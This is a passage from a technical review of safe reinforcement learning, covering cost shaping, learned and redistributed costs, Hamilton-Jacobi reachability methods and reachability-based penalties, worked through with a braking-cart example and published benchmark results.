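With shaped costs, the cost critic learns Q_c(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q_c(s, a). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives the equivalent result for rewards. The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions does not change. For a critic stored as a table, shaping has the same effect as starting its entries at Φ(s) instead of zero, so a good potential speeds up learning. On the coasting run, an untrained critic has a target of 0.4 for the move into (4, 4) the first time the cart makes it, before the cost of the crash has propagated back to that move. A bad potential slows learning because training has to correct the starting values, but it does not change the problem.

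Shaping does not reduce the noise in the cost measurement used to update the multiplier, because each episode's shaped total is its recorded cost minus the starting potential. The simplest arrangement is to train the critic on the shaped cost and update the multiplier with the recorded cost and the original budget, which then needs no correction.

An early test on costs gave mixed results. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, described forbidden behaviour with a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state with each move and enters a violating state when the agent completes a forbidden pattern. One such pattern was moving left, right, left and right in succession. Their potential depends on the automaton's state q:

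Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps until the next violation / baseline)

The potential is 1 at a violation, 0.5 when the expected wait until a violation equals the baseline, and close to zero when a violation is far off. The expected wait was estimated from the current policy's episodes and updated between them, so the potential still depends on observed violations.

In navigation tasks, the shaped cost gave more reward for the same cost only when the penalty weight was small, where reward and cost were both high. Quint and colleagues also tried fixed penalties in three Atari games, with and without the dense term. The dense term was part of the setting with the fewest violations in three of the eight combinations of game and constraint, and part of the setting with the highest reward in three. Giving the agent the automaton's state as an extra input helped more consistently. Besides having the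 right form, a potential evidently has to predict danger better than the critic soon would.

### Permanent charges in practice

Researchers have often ignored these conditions and tried costs that seemed sensible. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) examines why constrained agents keep violating their constraints even when the limit is zero. It uses PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. CPO solves a small constrained problem at each update instead of adjusting a multiplier.

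Their first dense cost was the distance by which the robot had moved closer to the nearest hazard, or zero if it had moved away:

c_t = max(d_{t−1} − d_t, 0),

where d_t is the distance at step t. CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint, but its reward suffered badly. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. He and colleagues put the contrast down to differences between the algorithms. A robot can hardly cross a room without approaching something, so a limit of zero on this cost is practically impossible to meet. When CPO is over its limit it concentrates on reducing cost, while PPO-Lagrangian keeps weighing cost against reward, and this probably explains the result.

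They also let the cost go negative when the robot moved away. Both algorithms then failed to reach zero violations. The cost was a potential difference alone, with no term for the violation itself. Its total over an episode is the starting distance minus the final distance, regardless of what happened in between. Zero was also the wrong limit for this cost. The result is therefore evidence against replacing the original cost with a potential difference, not against adding one to it.

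He and colleagues then searched for a cost automatically. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that turned the robot's hazard sensor readings into a nonnegative cost, which they added to the original cost. They started with 50 random candidates, trained an agent with each of the two algorithms on every candidate, and kept the 10% with the fewest true violations. They then made random changes to the survivors to produce the next generation. When more than 10% of the candidates had no violations, they favoured those with the highest reward.

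Agents trained with the best-performing cost reached zero violations in the original task and in three others with different goals or obstacles, while the same algorithms without it did not. The cost also worked on a wheeled robot. On a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO earned almost no reward with or without the added cost. The added cost lowered rewards, as expected, because nothing later offsets it. A hand-tuned safety margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations but reduced reward more.

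The combined cost never fell to its limit of zero, so the agents did not solve the constrained problem they were given. Instead, the added cost constantly pushed them away from hazards. That can be a reasonable trade if any violation is unacceptable, but it does not fit a budget that permits one failure in a hundred. The search also takes a lot of computation, since every generation of 50 candidates requires 100 complete training runs, and many of those runs involve agents that violate the constraint.

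### Spreading a recorded failure over its episode

Redistribution changes when the agent incurs cost within an episode, but not the episode's total cost. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) applies it to offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes. A human or an automatic monitor stops each episode at its first unsafe step, so an episode has either a cost of 1 at the end or no cost.

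Their method, RCI, trains a network that processes an episode step by step and predicts whether it contains a violation. If p_t is the prediction after step t, the new cost of that step is p_t − p_{t−1}, with p_0 = 0. The last step's cost is set so that the sum equals the recorded cost. If the predictions for the coasting cart are 0.3 after the first step and 0.7 after the second, the three step costs are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. They add up to the recorded cost of 1, so the budget stays the same. This is potential shaping with γ = 1 and a potential that depends on the whole episode so far and is zero at the start.

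The equivalence theorem follows because, if the new costs add up to the recorded cost in every episode, the average episode cost is the same under every policy. The same policies therefore meet the budget, and the Lagrangian is the same for every λ. The network's predictions don't need to be accurate for this to hold. Errors put costs on the wrong steps, but the final correction keeps each episode's total equal to the recorded cost.

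Gelo and colleagues define their CMDP with discounted costs but prove the theorem for undiscounted sums, so the theorem does not match the training method. With γ = 0.99, moving a cost of 1 from step 200 to step 100 raises its contribution to the discounted total from 0.13 to 0.37. The costs added and subtracted for a near miss also no longer cancel exactly. Adding 0.3 at step 100 and subtracting 0.3 at step 110 leaves about 0.01, which is the whole budget in the cart example. Discounting the subtracted costs correctly, as the shaping formula does, would remove this mismatch.

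The new cost also depends on the episode's history, but the critic receives only the current state and action, so it learns an average over the histories in the data. If the data comes from both careful and reckless drivers, the examples of braking in a given state may mostly follow one kind of history and the examples of accelerating another. Subtracting costs that were added earlier in the episode can then make one action look safer than it is. The critic may therefore rank the actions incorrectly even though the total costs are still correct.

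Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. For each task they recorded 5,000 episodes from policies that ignored safety. RCI and the baselines all used the same offline Lagrangian algorithm. One baseline received only the raw cost at the end, and another used a classifier trained to recognise unsafe episodes and the points where they ended. They report that RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, its reward did not differ significantly from an unconstrained agent's (p = 0.35), although with so few training runs the test could have missed a moderate loss.

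RCI may have worked because its critic's predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The critic trained on raw costs predicted almost no cost except at the point of failure, even when the car was already dangerously close to others. RCI also kept its advantage when Gelo and colleagues shifted the stopping points by up to 15 steps, and when they gave a fifth of the episodes the wrong label.

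For each method, Gelo and colleagues trained policies under five budgets and reported the one with the fewest violations, so the comparison shows how safe each method's safest policy is, not how well the method meets a given budget. They took the budgets from percentiles of the episodes' costs, but an undiscounted episode cost can only be 0 or 1, so the budgets must be on a different scale from the theorem's. They also acknowledge that the network learns which situations tend to precede violations, not necessarily which actions cause them.

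### Learning a cost from accepted and rejected episodes

Sometimes the designer knows neither the cost nor the limit, but a person can tell whether an episode was acceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns a cost from such judgements. It assumes that a violation is irreversible, as with a crash or an exhausted budget, so an episode that becomes unacceptable stays unacceptable.

Their network gives every step a factor f_t between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that no violation has happened yet. A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a low factor marks a step where the probability dropped sharply. The designer chooses the share q of episodes that should be acceptable, and the constraint is

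E[f_0 · f_1 · … · f_{T−1}] ≥ q.

A CMDP needs a sum of costs rather than a product, so Low and colleagues define the cost of a step as −log f_t and the budget as −log q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so any policy that meets the new budget also meets the constraint above, though a policy that meets that constraint may exceed the new budget.

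The difference can be large. With q = 0.9 the budget is 0.105. Suppose the estimated probability is 0.01 in 5 per cent of episodes and 1 in the rest. The average probability is about 0.95, which is above 0.9, but the average cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, more than twice the budget. The constraint also becomes stricter as the network's estimates approach 0 or 1. The method caps the cost of a step at 7, and if every violation reached that cap on a single step, the budget would allow violations in only 1.5 per cent of episodes instead of 10 per cent. Low and colleagues expect the gap to shrink during training as the estimates vary less between episodes, but that would require the policy to violate the constraint very rarely or the estimates to stay away from 0 and 1. Discounting the costs, as they do for continuing tasks, can instead loosen the limit.

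TraCeS replaces an unknown cost with a learned nonnegative one. Because no factor exceeds 1, later steps cannot reduce the accumulated cost, so a near miss that resembles rejected episodes adds to it permanently. RCI has the stronger guarantee here, but it needs a budget on a known kind of failure.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks. A hidden cost with a limit of 25 generated the labels, and the agent saw neither. Their main results cover eight of the tasks, with eight training runs each:

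| Method | What the agent knew | Tasks with average cost within 25 | Labelled episodes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Cost and limit | 5 of 8 | None needed |
| PID Lagrangian | Cost and limit | 7 of 8 | None needed |
| RLSF, an earlier method | Limit | 7 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| Simple learned cost and limit | Neither | 3 of 8 | 6,000 to 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 8 of 8 | 2,749 to 5,830 |

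TraCeS earned up to 21 per cent less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the eight tasks, although PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit on two of those seven. The labels marked whether a single episode exceeded 25, and the averages also don't show how often that happened.

On these tasks the agent received a yes-or-no label every 20 steps rather than once per episode. A 1,000-step episode could therefore supply 50 labels, and the 4,657 labelled episodes of a simulated four-legged robot could supply more than 200,000. In a smaller study, a person judged whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes per training run, TraCeS avoided violations more often than the two other methods that learn from labels.

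Low and colleagues found that the learned cost tended to peak near the moment when the hidden cost crossed its limit. This is a good sign for identifying which part of a rejected episode caused the rejection. For the braking cart, a peak at that moment would be too late, because the cost should peak at the decisive mistake, which comes before the crash.

### What analysis of the system could add

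These methods are the baseline for any cost derived from formal analysis. RCI needs a few thousand recorded episodes, TraCeS needs a few thousand labelled ones, and neither requires knowledge of the system's dynamics. A reachability or barrier calculation is worth the effort only if, compared with a network that learns from the failures themselves, it makes training safer or produces a better policy for the same number of failures.

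Its clearest advantage is that it can identify danger before anyone has seen a failure. RCI and TraCeS learn from recorded failures, and AutoCost ranks its candidates by the violations they fail to prevent. For the cart, the designer can set Φ before training starts, using 1 in every state that the braking-distance formula marks and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, the coasting run from (12, 4) then has shaped costs of 0, 1 and 0. The cost of 1 falls on the move from (8, 4) to (4, 4), when the cart misses its last chance to brake, and the crash adds no further cost. The budget stays the same because the starting potential is zero.

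The calculation depends on how hard the cart can brake. On a wet floor the true stopping distance is longer, so the formula misses some unrecoverable states. If the formula is used only as a potential, this mistake slows learning but leaves the limit on crashes unchanged. If it replaces the crash cost, the agent incurs no cost for a crash until it enters a marked state, and the measured cost can fall below the true crash rate when an episode ends before then. A formula that is too cautious would instead assign a cost to states from which the cart can still stop, and if it replaced the crash cost, nothing later would cancel that cost. The designer also has to define failure in terms the analysis can use, such as a set of positions or a rule about sequences of events, whereas a person can reject a run without doing this. No such formula is available for a legged robot or a car in traffic, so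 an algorithm has to compute the unrecoverable states from a model or estimate them from experience.

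## Reachability: finding the states from which failure cannot be avoided

The braking-distance formula separates the states in which the cart can still stop from those in which it cannot. Reachability analysis finds the same kind of boundary for other systems by working backwards from the unsafe states. It can also measure how much margin a recoverable state has left, which a designer could use as a dense safety cost.

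### Working backwards from the wall

A backward reachable set contains the states from which a system can get into some target region. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) uses the backward reachable tube, a version that allows any arrival time up to a deadline. The tube contains every state from which at least one choice of controls leads into the target. That definition suits a target the system should reach, but for a target it should avoid, "at least one" has to become "every". The cart can always speed up and hit the wall, so the "at least one" definition would include all of its states. The "every" definition includes only states such as (6, 4), from which the cart hits the wall whatever actions it takes.

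The feasible set is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the feasible set of one policy, which contains the states from which that policy never fails, from the largest feasible set, which contains the states from which at least one policy never fails. Suppose a policy brakes only within five metres of the wall. From (12, 4) it coasts to (8, 4) and then to (4, 4), where braking is too late. So (12, 4) is outside this policy's feasible set but inside the largest one. Every state outside the largest feasible set is either unsafe or unrecoverable.

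An algorithm can find the largest feasible set by elimination. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with every state that is safe now and repeatedly remove those from which every action leads out of the remaining set. For the cart, the first pass removes (1, 2), the second (3, 3) and the third (6, 4). Wang and Zhang prove that under mild conditions the shrinking sets converge to the largest feasible set. The procedure needs only an indicator of failure, but it gives a yes or no for each state, so it doesn't distinguish the cart at (7, 4), which must brake on every step, from a cart parked a hundred metres away.

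### The best achievable worst margin

To grade the recoverable states, the designer supplies a margin ℓ(s) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. The distance x to the wall will do for the cart. The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value is then

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t).

Each policy's score is the smallest margin it ever has when starting from s, and V(s) is the best score any policy can achieve. Some policy stays safe forever from s if and only if V(s) is positive. Many papers measure violation instead of margin, which reverses the signs and swaps the maximum and minimum.

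Full braking is the safest policy and takes v(v − 1)/2 metres, so

V(x, v) = x − v(v − 1)/2.

The value is 6 at (12, 4) and 1 at (7, 4). At (6, 4) it is 0, although the wall is still six metres away. A negative value is the distance by which the cart would overshoot if the wall did not stop it.

The value also satisfies a recursion, where s' is the state that follows action a:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s')}

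At (12, 4) the three actions lead to these values:

| Action | Next state | Value there |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | (9, 3) | 6 |
| Coast | (8, 4) | 2 |
| Speed up | (7, 5) | −3 |

The best of the three values is 6, which is less than the current margin of 12, so V(12, 4) = 6. Coasting uses up four of the six spare metres, and speeding up makes a crash certain. An undiscounted cost critic for the best policy would predict zero cost for both braking and coasting, because the cart can still avoid a crash after either.

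The two kinds of critic also learn differently. An ordinary cost critic adds up indicator costs, which are zero until a crash, while the safety value keeps the smallest margin, and every step has a margin. Suppose an algorithm starts with V(s) = ℓ(s) and repeatedly applies the recursion to all states at once. Its estimate for (6, 4) goes from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. The first pass halves the estimate using only the step from (6, 4) to (3, 3), which is not a crash.

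Traditional solvers use a known model to compute V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart's grid has 10,000 points, but a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane has six state variables, so its grid has a trillion. This growth led researchers to estimate V by reinforcement learning instead.

### Discounting can change the sign

The recursion above is a poor training target because it has false solutions. If a critic predicted −100 everywhere, the smaller of ℓ(s) and −100 would be −100 in every state, and the equation would hold. Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019, which Yu and colleagues adapted for their own method. In terms of the margin, it is

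V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s')}.

One way to read it is that the episode stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, and the result is the present margin. With probability γ it continues, and the result is the worse of the present margin and the best outcome still available. The first term ties every estimate to a real margin, which rules out the false solution. Repeated updates now converge to a single answer, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

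The discount also mixes the large safety margins of early steps into the value. With γ = 0.99, the value at (6, 4) is about 0.1 instead of 0, so an unrecoverable state looks barely safe. The error grows with the length of the braking manoeuvre. At a speed of 20 and a distance of 185 metres, which is 5 metres too short to stop, the true value is −5, but the discounted value is about +7.7. With γ = 0.999, the discounted value is −3.7, which has the correct sign.

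El-Hajj and colleagues solve this problem by discounting the margin itself. They work mainly with a target to be reached and note that the version for avoidance is analogous. In discrete steps, it reads

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of γ^t ℓ(s_t),

with the recursion V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γ max_a V(s')}. Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the cart at 185 metres keeps a negative value. They prove that the equation has a unique solution to which repeated updates converge, and their numerical results agreed closely with standard Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

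Over an unlimited horizon, however, this version gives every recoverable state the value zero, because γ^t ℓ(s_t) shrinks towards zero if the cart stays safe forever. The sign is right, but the value no longer distinguishes (7, 4) from a cart parked a hundred metres away, which is a drawback for a dense cost. A finite horizon preserves some of the difference, on a smaller scale.

Wang and Zhang note that discounting leaves small values over long horizons, so a small network error can put a state on the wrong side of zero. They therefore train classifiers, whose targets are always 0 or 1, on recorded data, with one classifier for each round of elimination. On 17 simulated driving and robot tasks, their method met the average cost limit every time and had the lowest average cost of the methods they compared. They also prove that the learned set contains no unrecoverable states, but the proof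 assumes a deterministic system and classifier errors within a known bound.

### From a margin to a dense cost

The following construction is an illustration, which none of these papers tests. It turns the undiscounted value into a potential for the shaping formula:

Φ(s) = 1 − V(s)/6, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and zero when the episode ends.

The potential is 1 in an unrecoverable state and 0 when the cart has at least six metres to spare. With γ = 1, a cart that coasts from (12, 4) into the wall has these costs:

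| Move | Value before | Value after | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) to (8, 4) | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| (8, 4) to (4, 4) | 2 | −2 | 0.33 |
| (4, 4) to the wall | −2 | – | 0 |

The costs add up to 1, the original crash cost, because the starting potential is zero. The earlier potential, which only marked unrecoverable states, assigned the whole cost to the second move. The graded version assigns most of it to the first move, which used up four of the six spare metres.

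If the cart coasts once and then brakes, its value stays at 2 until it stops. The potential stays at 0.67 until the episode ends, when its drop to zero cancels the earlier cost. Adding 1 − V(s)/6 as a separate cost at every step would instead penalise a cart for parking near the wall, and nothing would cancel that penalty later.

The published methods do more with V than shape a cost, so its errors matter more there.

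### Reachability as the constraint

Yu and colleagues replace the cumulative cost constraint with one on the safety value. Their method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), requires that the current policy never violate the constraint from any starting state in the largest feasible set. It has no budget, so it suits only problems where the agent must never enter an unsafe state.

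The critic learns the worst future violation W(s) under the current policy, which is the negative of that policy's smallest margin. Its target is a discounted recursion like Fisac's, with the policy's own next action in place of the best one. Since every starting state has its own constraint, every state also has its own multiplier λ(s), which a network predicts. The policy maximises the average over starting states of

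R(s) − λ(s) W(s),

where R(s) is the expected discounted reward from s. Where W(s) is positive, λ(s) rises, and where it is negative, λ(s) falls. A policy that brakes too late from (8, 4) but in time from (30, 4) therefore raises the weight on safety near the wall and lowers it further away. A single multiplier would have to compromise between the two.

The algorithm does not need the largest feasible set in advance. In an unrecoverable state, no policy can make W(s) acceptable, so λ(s) keeps rising until it reaches a cap that the designer sets. If the cap is high, reward has little influence in these states, and the policy minimizes the violation. Yu and colleagues prove that the result approaches the solution of the intended problem as the cap goes to infinity.

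In this design, λ(s) responds to the critic's predicted margin and can keep rising even when no crashes occur, whereas a single λ driven by measured costs falls after every batch without a crash. The drawback of using predictions is that any error in the critic directly affects the multiplier.

Yu and colleagues first tested RCRL on a point mass with limited acceleration that must stay within bounds. The learned feasible set closely matched the one from a numerical solver. They then trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle while staying at a height between 0.5 and 1.5, though parts of the circle lay outside that range. In results averaged over five runs, RCRL learned to avoid all violations and followed the circle closely wherever the height constraint allowed. An ordinary Lagrangian method earned more reward but violated the height constraint. In Safety Gym, where the agent estimated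 distances from simulated lidar, RCRL satisfied the constraints best of the methods they compared.

RCRL does not prevent safety violations during training. Yu and colleagues report more violations early on, because the policy explores the edge of the feasible set rather than staying well inside it. Their convergence proof also assumes a finite, deterministic system, but the tasks in their experiments are continuous.

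### Reachability with random outcomes

In a random environment, a feasible set that requires certainty could be nearly empty. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with φ(s), the probability that a policy ever enters an unsafe state from s. Their method, RESPO, trains a network p(s) towards

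max{1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, γ p(s')}.

The discount makes sooner failures score higher, a property that can also be useful in a penalty on the current policy. RESPO uses p(s) to decide how much reward should count. With C(s) as the expected discounted cost, the policy maximises the average of

(1 − p(s)) (R(s) − λ C(s)) − p(s) C(s).

In states where failure is impossible, this objective is the ordinary Lagrangian with a budget of zero. As the probability of failure p(s) rises, reward gets less weight, until at p(s) = 1 the policy only reduces cost. At p(s) = 0.3, for example, reward has a weight of 0.7 and cost has a weight of 0.7λ + 0.3.

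Ganai and colleagues object to RCRL's worst-violation critic for two reasons. If the policy becomes safer at one point in an episode but its worst moment stays the same, the value of earlier states does not change, so the improvement gives no signal. A policy can also accumulate any number of smaller violations without making the value worse. RESPO uses accumulated cost instead. In a deterministic system with γ close enough to 1, its optimal policy is guaranteed, unlike RCRL's, to return to the feasible set whenever possible, with the lowest total cost on the way.

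The probability p(s) should describe the safest policy, but the data comes from the current one. Ganai and colleagues handle this by training p more slowly than the policy and faster than λ. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that how closely p then approaches the safest policy's value depends on λ, which is finite in practice. Reward was lower when Ganai and colleagues made p learn either faster or slower than intended. When p learned too fast, it matched the current policy's failures, and when it learned too slowly, λ could become very large before p had settled. With a budget of zero, λ cannot decrease, and the factor 1 − p(s) only slows its rise in states where failure is likely.

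That factor matters a lot in practice. PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward, while RESPO earned much more. In a navigation task with buttons and moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. On a simulated running robot, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward among the safety methods.

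RESPO's cost is zero in every safe state, and the labels for p come only from violations, so it has the same shortage of examples as an ordinary cost critic. RCRL avoids this problem because its margin changes from step to step. Although both methods use reachability, RCRL is therefore the better source of dense warnings.

### How the methods hold up in 2026

Newer papers use both methods as baselines. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) compares them with a method that has no multiplier and instead uses the safety value to switch between two objectives. In states that a learned critic classifies as feasible, the policy improves reward using only actions that the critic also accepts. In other states, it reduces the worst violation.

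Their policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It can represent several separate good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The policies in RCRL and RESPO have action distributions with a single peak, so they may compromise between left and right and run into the obstacle.

The experiments compared the reachability methods with two Lagrangian methods, CAL and ALGD, on two simulated robots with speed limits. Cost is the number of steps in a 1,000-step episode at which the robot exceeds its speed limit, and CAL and ALGD were trained with a cost budget of 25. The figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

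| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 |
| RESPO | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 |
| CAL | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 |
| ALGD | 2,695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |

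RCRL's average on HalfCheetah combines two very different outcomes. In two of the five runs, its multiplier fell to about zero, and the policy then broke the speed limit on almost every step. These runs show that state-dependent multipliers can fail badly, although Li and colleagues used their own version of RCRL and tuned it for a shorter training period than its original settings were designed for, which may partly explain the collapse. RESPO stayed within the budget on both tasks but trained for ten million steps, against one million for the others.

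On three flight tasks, Safe Score Matching tracked a circular path most accurately and stabilised a simulated F-16 most often. Few of the states it classified as safe led to a violation. But on the circular path, RESPO's safety predictions were more precise and covered more states.

A smaller comparison, on a navigation task, suggests that reachability is only part of the explanation. A diffusion policy with an ordinary Lagrangian cost and a budget of 5 earned a reward of 36.25 at a cost of 1.58, while a single-peaked policy earned 30.89 at a cost of 8.25. Safe Score Matching earned 36.10 at a cost of 1.00. On this task, most of the improvement over the single-peaked policy came from the more flexible policy class.

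### A probability bound, and why training does not use it

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which an agent must reach a target without entering an unsafe state. It must succeed with at least a required probability and keep some other cost, such as energy, as low as possible. Their value is low when the outlook is good:

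V(s) = max{u(s), min{w(s), γ E[V(s')]}}

Here u(s) is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, for some positive constant M, while w(s) is −M in the target and positive elsewhere. If V(s) is negative, the current policy provably succeeds from s with probability at least −V(s)/M.

The bound can be very loose. If a policy always reaches the target after exactly 100 steps and γ = 0.99, then V(s) is −0.37M, which guarantees a success rate of only 37 per cent. Pan and colleagues required 50 per cent in their experiments, so this perfect policy would fail their test. They therefore divide the bound by a learned estimate of the average of γ^T over successful episodes, where T is the number of steps to the target. In the example, the correction gives the true probability of 1. But the corrected number, which their algorithm uses, is no longer a guaranteed lower bound, as they acknowledge.

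The designer can let w(s) vary with the state, so the agent gets a signal long before it arrives. Pan and colleagues compared this equation with one that uses only an indicator for the target, under the same training budget:

| Task | Success with indicator | Success with shaped function |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper | 32% | 94% |
| PointGoal | 45% | 78% |
| FixedWing | 47% | 88% |

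The large gains are direct evidence that a denser signal helps an agent learn a reachability value. However, only the target signal is denser. The safety function u(s) still has only two values, so the experiment does not test early warning of danger.

Pan and colleagues used RESPO as a baseline, and it did worse than their own method on both simulated robots with random disturbances. This is weak evidence about RESPO's quality as a safety method, because they had to restate the task with cumulative costs to apply RESPO, and they consider the restated problem a poor match for the original.

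### What the network and the designer contribute

An exact safety value proves that some policy can stay safe, but a trained network only approximates that value. Li and colleagues show that if the learned value is never wrong by more than ε, every state with a learned margin of at least ε is truly feasible. For example, if a critic for the cart could be wrong by two metres, the agent would have to treat the state (7, 4) as unsafe even with a learned value of 1. They assume such a bound without establishing one, and in their experiments they left the threshold on the learned value at zero.

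In their quadrotor tests with the standard settings, 2.2 per cent of 500 episodes contained a violation. When the algorithm compared 32 candidate actions per state during training instead of 8, there were no violations, but the average final error rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Even with no violations in 500 episodes, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A certificate requires a proof that every state the network labels as safe has an action leading to another state with that label. None of these methods includes such a check on its trained network.

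The margin also contains information that an indicator cost does not. For the cart, the designer could use x, or x² with a minus sign beyond the wall, or +1 before the wall and −1 from the wall onwards. All three give the same feasible set, which depends only on how the cart brakes, but they give different values within it. The values at (12, 4) and (8, 4) are 6 and 2 with the first margin, 36 and 4 with the second, and 1 and 1 with the third. For the F-16, the margin combines limits on altitude, angles, sideways position and roll rate, so the scaling of each term affects which danger appears more severe.

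This complicates comparisons with sparse costs. Yu and colleagues define the ordinary cost as 1 on each violating step, while RCRL learns from a continuous distance. When RCRL outperforms a Lagrangian method trained on the sparse cost, some of the advantage may come from the distance rather than reachability. A fairer baseline would use the same distance, for example as a shaping potential.

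## A penalty for how soon the current policy will fail

The safety value V describes what the best possible policy could still achieve, but an agent in training usually follows a much worse one. A cart at (12, 4) has six metres to spare if it brakes at once, but if its current policy always coasts, it hits the wall on the third step. A critic can learn to predict that failure, and the designer can penalize the agent at every step based on the prediction. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz tested this in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, a preprint from October 2026. Their method, RADPO, is the closest tested example of a dense reachability cost in Lagrangian-style training, although it learns reachability from experience instead of deriving it from a formal analysis.

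### First-hit reachability

Let e_t be 1 if step t has a cost above zero, and 0 otherwise. First-hit reachability is the expected discount factor at the first such step under a given policy. It satisfies

F(s_t) = E[e_t + (1 − e_t) γ_c F(s_{t+1})],

where γ_c is a discount factor used only for this score, and F is zero once the episode has ended. The factor 1 − e_t ends the calculation at the first cost event, so F always lies between 0 and 1.

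With γ_c = 0.9, a cart that coasts from (12, 4) crashes on its third transition and scores 0.9² = 0.81, while a cart that brakes from there never crashes and scores 0. The best-policy value is 6 for both carts, because (12, 4) is recoverable whatever the current policy does. A cart at (6, 4) that brakes fully also crashes on its third transition and scores 0.81, although no policy could have saved it. F measures whether the agent will fail under its current policy, so it doesn't separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones as V does.

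The difference affects how well each score ranks actions. Suppose the cart at (12, 4) takes one action and then follows a fixed policy:

| First action | Next state | F there, if the cart then coasts | F there, if it then brakes | V there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (9, 3) | 0.81 | 0 | 6 |
| Coast | (8, 4) | 0.90 | 0 | 2 |
| Speed up | (7, 5) | 0.90 | 0.90 | −3 |

Under the coasting policy, braking once barely improves F, and coasting and speeding up give the same value. Under the braking policy, speeding up makes F worse, but braking and coasting give the same value. The penalty for an action therefore changes as the policy improves, and it disappears for a policy that never fails.

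A single score also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. The half-trained policy, which brakes nine times out of ten and otherwise coasts, crashes from (7, 4) with a probability of 0.34, but its score there is only 0.28 because some of the crashes come later. If a clock had a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step, F would be the probability that the first failure comes before the clock stops. A crash certain to come on the nineteenth step scores only 0.15, so with γ_c = 0.9 the warning is strong only over the last ten steps or so before a crash.

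Two papers used the recursion before RADPO. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) used it to reject risky actions, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) used it to decide when a second policy should take control and steer the agent back to safety. RESPO's failure probability has a similar recursion but is meant to describe the safest policy rather than the current one.

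### From the score to a shaped reward

RADPO trains eight networks to predict F from the state and uses their average. For each stored step, the target is

e_t + (1 − e_t) γ_c F(s_{t+1}),

using a slowly updated copy of the network for the prediction on the right. The agent's reward for the step then becomes

r_t − βλF(s_{t+1}),

where β is a fixed coefficient that the designer chooses for each task. The penalty uses the next state because that is where the action has taken the agent. If βλ = 1, the coasting cart has a penalty of 0.9 for moving to (8, 4) and 1 for moving to (4, 4), both before it hits the wall. The crash itself adds no penalty, since the episode is then over.

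A reward critic learns the discounted total of the shaped rewards and is the policy's only source of information about safety. The policy is a diffusion model, like the one Li and colleagues combined with the best-policy value. To improve the policy, RADPO samples 32 candidate actions in a state, scores them with the reward critic and trains it to produce the high-scoring ones more often.

Unlike potential differences, which preserve a constraint, these penalties can change it because nothing later cancels them. However, a policy that never fails has a score of zero everywhere and incurs no penalty. If the critic is accurate, RADPO ranks such policies by reward alone, even if some drive close to the wall. A fixed penalty for being near the wall would count against those that do.

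### Why λ is now a feedback controller

The score cannot enforce a budget by itself, because it ignores everything after the first cost event. RADPO therefore keeps a separate budget signal and updates λ from the costs the agent actually incurred:

λ ← λ + α(C − b)/b, limited to the range from 0 to 10

Here C is the average undiscounted cost of recently completed episodes and α is a step size. The update divides C's excess over the budget by the budget, so λ rises by α when C is twice the budget.

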